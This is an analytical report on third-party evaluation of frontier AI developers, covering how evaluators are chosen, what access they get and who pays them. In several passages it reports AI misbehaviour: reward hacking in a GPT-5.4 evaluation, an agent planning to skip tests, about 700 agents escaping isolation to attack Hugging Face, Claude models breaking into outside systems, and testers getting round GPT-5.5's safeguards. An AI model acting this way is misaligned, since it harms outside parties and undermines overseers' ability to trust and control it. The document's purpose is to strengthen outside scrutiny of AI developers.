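Developers make most of the equivalent decisions themselves, including the choice of evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that they decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model on their own initiative risk losing access or receiving legal threats. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review. The highest is for auditors who have enforceable rights of access and are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall in between, because the audited company pays a separate organisation to do them. The scale combines appointment and payment, so it has no obvious place for an evaluator like METR, which takes no money from developers but needs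 their invitation to examine unreleased models.

It is unclear how much the type of evaluator affects the verdict. The LSE group coded the published reports it had collected and found that 52 per cent of those by academics were positive, compared with 58 per cent of those by private consultants and 62 per cent of those by the government's own researchers. A sceptic would predict this order, but the differences are too small to be statistically significant.

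An evaluator's tools can also be too similar to the developer's. *Who Audits Whom*, which covers AI systems that audit other AI systems, points out that two systems built on the same model are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose the developer's checks and the evaluator's checks each miss a certain fault 10 per cent of the time. Both miss it 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 5.5 per cent of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09). The same reasoning applies to human evaluators who rely on the developer's own test software or list of test cases.

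**Which risks.** The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out three purposes for bringing in an outside assessor:

- Confirmation: the assessor checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, for example by re-running a test or asking whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.
- Robustness: the assessor applies methods of its own choosing, or attacks the model's safeguards as a criminal might.
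- Supplementation: the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists who help to design internal tests.

Only robustness work lets the assessor choose its methods freely. Confirmation can expose bad reasoning, as METR's spring review of Anthropic's Risk Report did, but it starts from claims the developer chose to make. METR could judge the risk as well as the reasoning largely because it had also run its own tests. Supplementation is useful to developers, but the Forum describes it more as a way to extend the developer's testing than to evaluate safety claims, so a developer should not present it as an independent check.

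According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves both the timing and the depth to the developers. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from the capability levels that a developer treats as dangerous. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but the first estimate of how far away a model is normally comes from the developer's own tests. Weak tests could make a dangerous model look harmless and also qualify it for the lighter outside check.

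The choice of risks also leaves gaps in what audits cover. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments with non-public access mostly examine a model's capabilities and, increasingly, its tendencies, focusing on deception and on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. They know of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. An evaluator that has agreed to test whether a model helps with biological weapons can do so thoroughly without assessing whether the company's managers ignore warnings.

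The same model can behave differently depending on its safeguards, how much reasoning it may do and which tools it can use. Its performance also depends on the harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and chances to retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to report all of these. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to verify that the system they tested is the one customers get. They note that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which can invalidate earlier results.

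Brundage and colleagues write that assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days, whereas certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months. A short test for a dangerous capability tends to favour the developer, because an evaluator that runs out of time will report not finding it. Limits on computing power have a similar effect. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that score was a lower bound on the model's ability.

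A rushed evaluation can also hurt the developer. According to OpenAI, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, which is known as reward hacking. Excluding those cases reduced the estimate to about six hours. An evaluator without time for that review would have published the 13-hour estimate.

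**Whether testing depends on a launch.** Outside evaluators rarely get access to a model more than a few weeks before its release, according to Brundage and colleagues. By then the company may have told customers and investors to expect the model, so a bad result comes at an awkward time, like a bad evaluation of a policy that ministers have already announced. Testing only before launches also misses models that a developer uses internally and never releases, which outside assessors typically cannot see. An evaluator can avoid depending on launches by setting its own schedule and scope, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report, but only if developers agree to take part.

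**What counts as a pass.** Brundage and colleagues find that the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit. They think auditors should define their own metrics and success criteria and record them before seeing any results (pre-registration). The GPT-5.4 figures show why the timing matters. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above ten hours, the first estimate would have triggered them, but METR's revised estimate would not. METR had good grounds for the revision. But if nobody has agreed beforehand how to count reward hacking, an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision is justified or merely convenient.

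OpenAI's guidance helps with much of this. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models or testing safeguards, and to report the budget and the checks they ran. It also treats results as flawed measurements if the evaluator could have drawn out more of the model's abilities, even though low scores on dangerous tasks are convenient for a company that wants to release a model. It advises evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator that used nothing else would be relying entirely on the developer's tools.

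The guidance does not call for reports to disclose who chose the claim, the budget or the deadline. A report could therefore follow every recommendation without telling readers that the company had ruled out the most worrying test. The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend.

### Shopping for a favourable evaluator

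A developer that is free to choose its evaluator can look for one likely to give a good verdict, even if all the evaluators are honest. It could read past reports and avoid evaluators whose findings were severe. It could ask several organisations for proposals and pick the one with the least demanding tests. It could also let a critical evaluator's contract lapse and hire another for the next model.

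Suppose a model is so close to a danger threshold that only 30 per cent of competent evaluators would judge it to be below the threshold. A developer that hires an evaluator at random has a 30 per cent chance of a reassuring verdict. If it can get preliminary views from four evaluators before signing a contract, the chance that at least one will be reassuring is 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). The real figure would be lower because evaluators use similar methods and would often agree, but the selected verdict would still be more reassuring than a typical one.

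A developer can end up in much the same position without meaning to. An evaluator that proposes three months of attacks on the safeguards will often lose to one that proposes ten days of standard tests, because the second is cheaper and fits the launch schedule. A developer may also have good reasons to change evaluators, such as poor work, a security lapse or a need for different expertise. An outsider who sees only the final choice cannot tell these cases apart.

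Brundage and colleagues say that companies sometimes do not disclose who their evaluators were. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. If readers don't know who evaluated a developer, they cannot tell when it has dropped a severe evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement partly to prevent this kind of shopping. If every contract guaranteed the same minimum access, testing time, freedom of method and reporting, evaluators could not win work by accepting less. Requiring the parties to announce an engagement when it begins would also make it harder to end it quietly after a bad preliminary result. OpenAI has already published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, and the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations set up in December 2025, has recommended baseline standards for such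 contracts.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, but say in a footnote that details of the scope would often be unsuitable for publication. Some details certainly are, such as the exact questions in a biological weapons test, but the LSE result is a reason to keep that exception narrow. Readers need to know which risks the parties left out and which side wanted to leave them out, and a developer can usually disclose that without helping an attacker.

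Under standard terms, a developer could still pick the evaluator with the mildest record. Only taking the choice away from the developer, for instance by assigning evaluators at random, would prevent this. The problem may also grow as the field does. A developer that needs specialists in AI deception has few organisations to choose from today. More evaluators would add expertise and capacity, but would also make it easier to find a lenient one.

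### One model, two questions

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and wants an outside evaluator to assess whether the model could break into a company's network without human help. The developer could ask a narrow question or a broad one. All the figures below are invented.

| | Narrow question | Broad question |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator must answer | Does the product, used as intended, complete the attack in more than 20% of attempts? | Could a skilled criminal group get the model to complete the attack in more than 20% of attempts? |
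| Safeguards | Switched on, and the evaluator does not try to get round them | Switched on, and the evaluator may try to get round them |
| Harness | A standard one | The best the evaluator can build |
| Budget per attempt | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
| Time allowed | 5 days | 6 weeks |
| Successful attempts | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Headline | Model is below the danger threshold for cyberattacks | Model can break into company networks |

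Both evaluators tested the same model, applied the same 20 per cent threshold and reported their results accurately. The large gap between those results is plausible because OpenAI documents each of the effects that would produce it. It reports the effect of a larger budget, and it found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks with a harness that preserved the relevant context. It also reports that testers from the UK AI Security Institute found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, then built a custom harness to apply it repeatedly.

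The narrow result is less reassuring than its headline, even within its own scope. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time needs eight attempts on average and has a 74 per cent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.875¹⁰). For this reason, OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success. At a hypothetical price of $100 an attempt, a successful break-in would cost about $800, which would deter few criminals. The evaluator can make this calculation from its own data, but a contract that covers only whether the model's success rate exceeds 20 per cent gives it no reason to.

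The developer did not ask anyone to change a finding in either case. The narrow evaluator could truthfully tell Morris and Clark that no one had pressured it to misrepresent anything. An unrestricted right to publish would only have let it publish the reassuring headline sooner.

The question can also be too broad. OpenAI warns that testers who assume too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is, and a developer could fairly object to a test that gave a petty criminal the resources of a government. The narrow test might be the right one for a business that wants to know whether the product will attack its network during ordinary use. But a decision about releasing the model to the public should account for attackers, who will not restrict themselves to the intended use.

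The narrow evaluator could still have written an honest headline, saying that the model completed 5 of 40 attacks with a limited budget, that nobody had tried to get round the safeguards, and that the developer had set both limits. A developer would find that headline much harder to use as evidence that its model was safe.

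## What the developer lets the evaluator see

The narrow evaluator in that example knew which limits the developer had set, but evaluators often know much less about what is missing from their evidence. If a developer hands over 40 incident logs and withholds a more serious one, an evaluator can analyse all 40 correctly, report honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion, even though nobody asked it to change a finding.

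Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but a careful analyst with only that statement could reasonably have guessed 1.3.

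Control over access also lets a developer influence an evaluator that has seen everything it asked for, because the developer can decline to invite it back. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined a hacking incident at OpenAI, the investigators disclosed that they knew their report might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But this concern could lead even an evaluator with a secure income and no wish to return to OpenAI to soften a sentence.

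### What each kind of access can support

An evaluator's conclusions can only be as broad as its access. The table sets out the main kinds.

| Access | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get the product to do | What the model can do without safeguards, and anything about unreleased models |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether the safeguards work |
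| Reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem) | What a model was apparently trying to do when it acted | Any reasoning the model did not write down |
| Internal models | Risks inside the company, including from models it never releases | Why a model behaves as it does |
| Training records | Whether training could have encouraged a behaviour | Whether the records are complete |
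| Incident logs | How known failures happened and how the company responded | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Staff interviews | Whether the company's written account matches what employees have seen | Anything staff do not know or are afraid to mention |

Evidence from one kind of access can be hard to interpret without another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning trace showed it planning to cheat by skipping software tests. A trace is weaker evidence if the evaluator gets only a summary of it, or if training has discouraged the model from writing down certain thoughts. An evaluator therefore needs to know something about the training to judge how far to trust the traces.

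Investigators need more access to explain an incident than to describe it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data to find how often similar incidents occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This requires retraining a model, which an outsider can hardly do without the developer's help.

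Who selects the evidence also matters. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 per cent of its runs. If the evaluator draws 60 runs at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will include misbehaviour (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), so finding none is evidence that the true rate is lower. If the developer picks the 60 runs and none includes misbehaviour, the evaluator can infer little about the rest.

### Four levels of assurance

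Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says.

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
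- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- **AAL-3** goes further in both respects. The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
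- **AAL-4** is the highest level, at which the auditor can rule out deception by the company on any matter important enough to affect the findings.

Only the first two levels are feasible now. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need technical and organisational advances, and they call for research and early pilots. So every current audit depends to some extent on the company's honesty, even if the auditor works on site. Readers can at least see this if the audit report states its level.

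A level also describes an audit at one moment. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator whose access ended with its report has no good way of knowing when those assumptions have stopped being true.

### Reviewing the developer's own report

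METR ran its early pilots with developers under confidentiality agreements. The developers volunteered access to models for each pilot and had no duty to continue it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* made clear that METR did not present this work as auditing.

METR got much deeper access in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would take autonomous actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the process ran from 20 August to late October. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and sample data from earlier tests. Its reviewers could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat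 channel and ask Apollo Research what it had observed when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. For example, METR asked whether the model had any unusual abilities that METR did not know about, and whether there was any reason to think the model's reasoning traces were misleading. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. This condition was useful because employees were the people most likely to recognise a false answer.

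The checklist exposed at least one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but an evaluator that had accepted the first answer would have unknowingly repeated the error.

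METR had no direct means of verifying Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used for Opus 4 exceeded that used for earlier models, although those estimates mattered to its assessment. It also planned confidential interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had completed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. But if one in five of the relevant employees had known of an error, one randomly chosen interviewee would have had a 20 per cent chance of knowing about it, while a group of ten would have had an 89 per cent chance of including at least one who did (1 − 0.8¹⁰). METR could not publish the checklist answers, so outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to them.

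METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment used less evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the private version of the August Risk Report. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, even though the public version includes a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors the internal use of its models, with a section on important limitations.

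Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the unflattering examples. But METR was working from one document that Anthropic had written. METR could criticize the reasoning and notice what the public version left out, but it could not discover an incident that Anthropic had overlooked or chosen to omit. Anthropic controlled this access, as it had in 2025, and also had the right to veto the review.

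By November, METR had much more information. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the August report, Anthropic provided the private version and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Access can help an evaluator understand the evidence as well as the company does, but sometimes the company doesn't understand it well either.

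### Six days at OpenAI

The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI was a harder test of access because it followed an incident. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices.

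The three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces. OpenAI's staff answered questions and collected further data on request. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

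The extra days improved the findings. The investigators first thought that a label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The fuller set of transcripts from that visit also let them trace almost any message to the agent that had sent it. They added at least one detail to the report after they had left the building, so they could not confirm it.

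OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It defined the relevant dates as 26 June to 13 July and agreed a list of seven questions. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. One researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have explained some of their behaviour. The investigators could not pursue this because it was also out of scope.

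METR also had no access to the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a defensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it meant that outsiders could not change the instructions or the environment to see whether the model behaved differently. METR could therefore report in detail what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but could say much less about what caused their behaviour.

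Three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

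In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could edit it, end the arrangement or decline to invite anyone next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first access proved insufficient. OpenAI did control the terms, but the report still documented a serious failure at the company in embarrassing detail, and readers would know far less if they had only OpenAI's account. Its findings on what happened within the permitted dates are fairly strong. It offers little evidence on whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, because OpenAI did not let anyone investigate that question.

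### Working inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company has since given METR's team equipment and workspace. Anthropic says its staff should share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It has given up the right to veto METR's publications but can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance.

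This arrangement removes several weaknesses of the earlier reviews. A team that stays in the building can follow up an odd result weeks later and notice a project or incident that no one thought to report. The arrangement could plausibly support an assessment at AAL-2 if the team has the time and skill to check what the company tells it.

A month before Anthropic published the terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argued that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

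The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. The embarrassment of doing so after such a public commitment offers some protection, but less against a gradual loss of access, such as slower answers or fewer invitations to meetings, which outsiders would not see. Daily contact with friendly colleagues may also make an evaluator more sympathetic to the company, though it's too early to tell how much that matters here.

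### Government testers

The British and American government institutes have relied mainly on access that developers grant voluntarily. In August 2024, the US institute now called CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given both institutes versions of its models with and without safeguards, and documents on how the safeguards worked and where they were weak. Most outside researchers get less useful access for testing safeguards. By comparing the versions, the institutes' testers can measure what a safeguard prevents.

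Evaluators have little time for this work. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an American framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary on paper, so a developer could in principle withdraw. But the article also reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market for several weeks. After seeing this, a company will think carefully before refusing a request from a government tester, whereas METR has no comparable power to discourage a refusal.

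The public knows little about how the American framework works in practice. The government would not release details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more of its findings. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it used its tests of unreleased models to warn that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An institute that tested only one company's models, or only models already on sale, would have struggled to spot this trend early.

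### Three dismissals and the fear of talking

Staff are often the only people who can tell an evaluator what to ask for. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

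The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Korbak answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what their instructions were. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since permission to speak to an evaluator is not unlimited. But the effect on other employees does not depend much on the answer. Employees who are unsure what they may share, and have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously or pass them to a manager. An interview that turns up no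 problems is then much weaker evidence that there are none.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In 2025, METR compared the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's pilot report, agreed that the missing details would plausibly benefit competitors, and judged the redactions reasonable on balance.

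Evaluators can also be a security risk, because an attacker who wants a developer's secrets might well prefer to target a small nonprofit that holds copies of them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

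Escapes from test environments in 2026 strengthened the case for caution. Apart from the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. AISI also had an incident during its own testing, so even a skilled evaluator may fail to contain a dangerous model.

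Developers responded with tighter controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says training of its most advanced models now happens without live internet access. TechCrunch reported in October that Anthropic was also cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. If developers apply the same rule to outsiders, evaluators will have to do more of their testing on the developer's own isolated computers. That is safer but gives the developer more control over the tools, the speed of the work and the records of what the evaluator did.

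These reasons justify letting a developer control where an evaluator works and what it can take away. They are much weaker reasons for letting the developer choose which incidents the evaluator learns about, or leave the most worrying period out of an investigation. A developer worried about leaks can show the evaluator all the relevant logs in a locked room.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, raises a different objection to relying on private access. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with perfect access therefore has to use its judgement, which outsiders cannot check if the evidence stays secret. This is a strong argument for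 publishing as much as possible, but evaluators still need private access because some evidence would help an attacker if published.

### Ways to make access harder to manipulate

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. This removes most of the risk of leaks from the evaluator's own systems. The main drawback, seen in the OpenAI investigation, is that evaluators cannot check a detail once they have left, so access should last until the report is final. Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. Given METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator should be wary of any summary it cannot compare with at least a random sample of the originals.

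**Minimum access terms.** Before the work starts, the parties could agree which models, traces and records the evaluator will see and for how long. They could also agree that the evaluator may draw its own random samples. If the developer later refused any of this access, the evaluator could say so publicly. The risk is that a company treats the minimum as a maximum and answers every further request by saying it has met the standard. The terms would also have to let the evaluator adjust the scope as issues emerge, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to do.

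METR's 2025 arrangement with Anthropic was a reasonable start because it let METR contact volunteers and other employees privately. A stronger version would let the evaluator choose whom to interview without telling managers. It would also state in writing what employees may discuss, and protect them from punishment if they keep to it. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could point to the specific rule an employee had broken. In a small team, managers may still be able to guess who said what.

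**Legal protection for good-faith testing.** Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers who test models uninvited. These are promises or laws that shield good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would apply only to people who follow established best practices, and would have to preserve remedies for real harm. It would be most useful to researchers who work through the public interface, who would rely less on the developer's goodwill. But it would not give anyone access to training records or incident logs, because protection from lawsuits does not require the developer to share them.

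## Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that has seen every record it asked for can still have a financial reason to soften its report. In the survey of American commissioners, four of 18 had signalled that they would not consider rehiring an evaluator who had disappointed them. Under a developer-pays model, the evaluated company pays the evaluator directly, so a company that dislikes a report also decides who gets the next contract.

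### What a critical report costs

Suppose an evaluator cares only about money. A critical report may cost it future work from the developer. A softened report may cost it more, but only if someone finds out. Softening the report pays if

d × V > q × C

- V is the profit the evaluator expects from future work for this developer.
- d is the amount by which a critical report lowers the chance of getting that work.
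- q is the probability that someone discovers the softening.
- C is what discovery would cost the evaluator in lost clients, donations or penalties.

In an invented example, future work for the developer is worth $2 million in profit to the evaluator, and a critical report lowers the chance of getting it from 90 to 50 per cent. A critical report therefore costs the evaluator $800,000 on average (0.4 × $2 million). Softening the report would cost the evaluator $10 million if discovered, but the probability of discovery is only 5 per cent, so the expected cost is $500,000. The evaluator therefore gains $300,000 on average by softening the report, but would lose money on average if the probability of discovery were above 8 per cent.

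An evaluator's reputation protects readers from a lenient report only if someone can detect the leniency. In AI, an outsider would usually need the confidential evidence behind the report to do so. This weakens the usual defence of developer-pays arrangements, which is that an evaluator's reputation is worth more than any one contract. That may be true, but if the probability of discovery is 1 per cent, the risk of losing a $10 million reputation adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of leniency.

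Real evaluators also care about honesty and the quality of their work. American evaluators said that pressure led to misrepresentation in only 16 per cent of episodes, so the inequality would poorly predict what any one evaluator will do. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for contracts can also come to favour the client without realising it. The inequality is more useful for comparing payment rules, because each rule changes at least one of its terms.

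### Polluting plants in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that changed several of those terms at once. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally chose and paid a private audit firm.

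Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Despite these rules, plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

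The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
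- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Roughly 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, but the reduction was still 19 points after the researchers adjusted for which plants had reported.

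About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Plants had good reason to worry about an accurate report, because the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about one in ten in the year before the study.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones cannot explain it. The same firm reported more truthfully when the plant could not replace it and someone might check its readings. This is a reason to be wary of defending an AI evaluator's payment terms by citing its good character.

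The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment, because every plant under the new system got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements. Without those measurements, a plant could pay the auditor extra for a false report. And an auditor assigned at random would still skimp on the work if the fee did not cover it. The researchers found some evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year helped by itself, but they had not randomised that part separately.

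In the inequality, random assignment brought d close to zero and repeat measurements raised q. The higher fee could also have raised C, since an auditor with a well-paid job has more to lose. That effect was probably weak, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who began taking proper measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit and received only 21,000 more. A generous fee from the audited company would instead raise V, giving the auditor more to lose by writing a critical report.

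Repeat measurements could work well for some AI tests, since a second team can use an identical copy of the model. If such checks raised the probability of discovery in the invented example from 5 to 20 per cent, the expected cost of softening would rise from $500,000 to $2 million. Judgements, such as whether a developer's evidence is adequate, are much harder to recheck because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree.

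The 80 per cent reduction cannot be used to predict the effect of similar changes in AI, because auditors in Gujarat were inventing readings on a large scale and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. But the old system shows that limiting consecutive audits and threatening auditors with decertification is not enough when the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor.

### When bond issuers began to pay

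A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and a better grade usually lets the borrower pay less interest. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference in timing to test whether the payer affects the grade.

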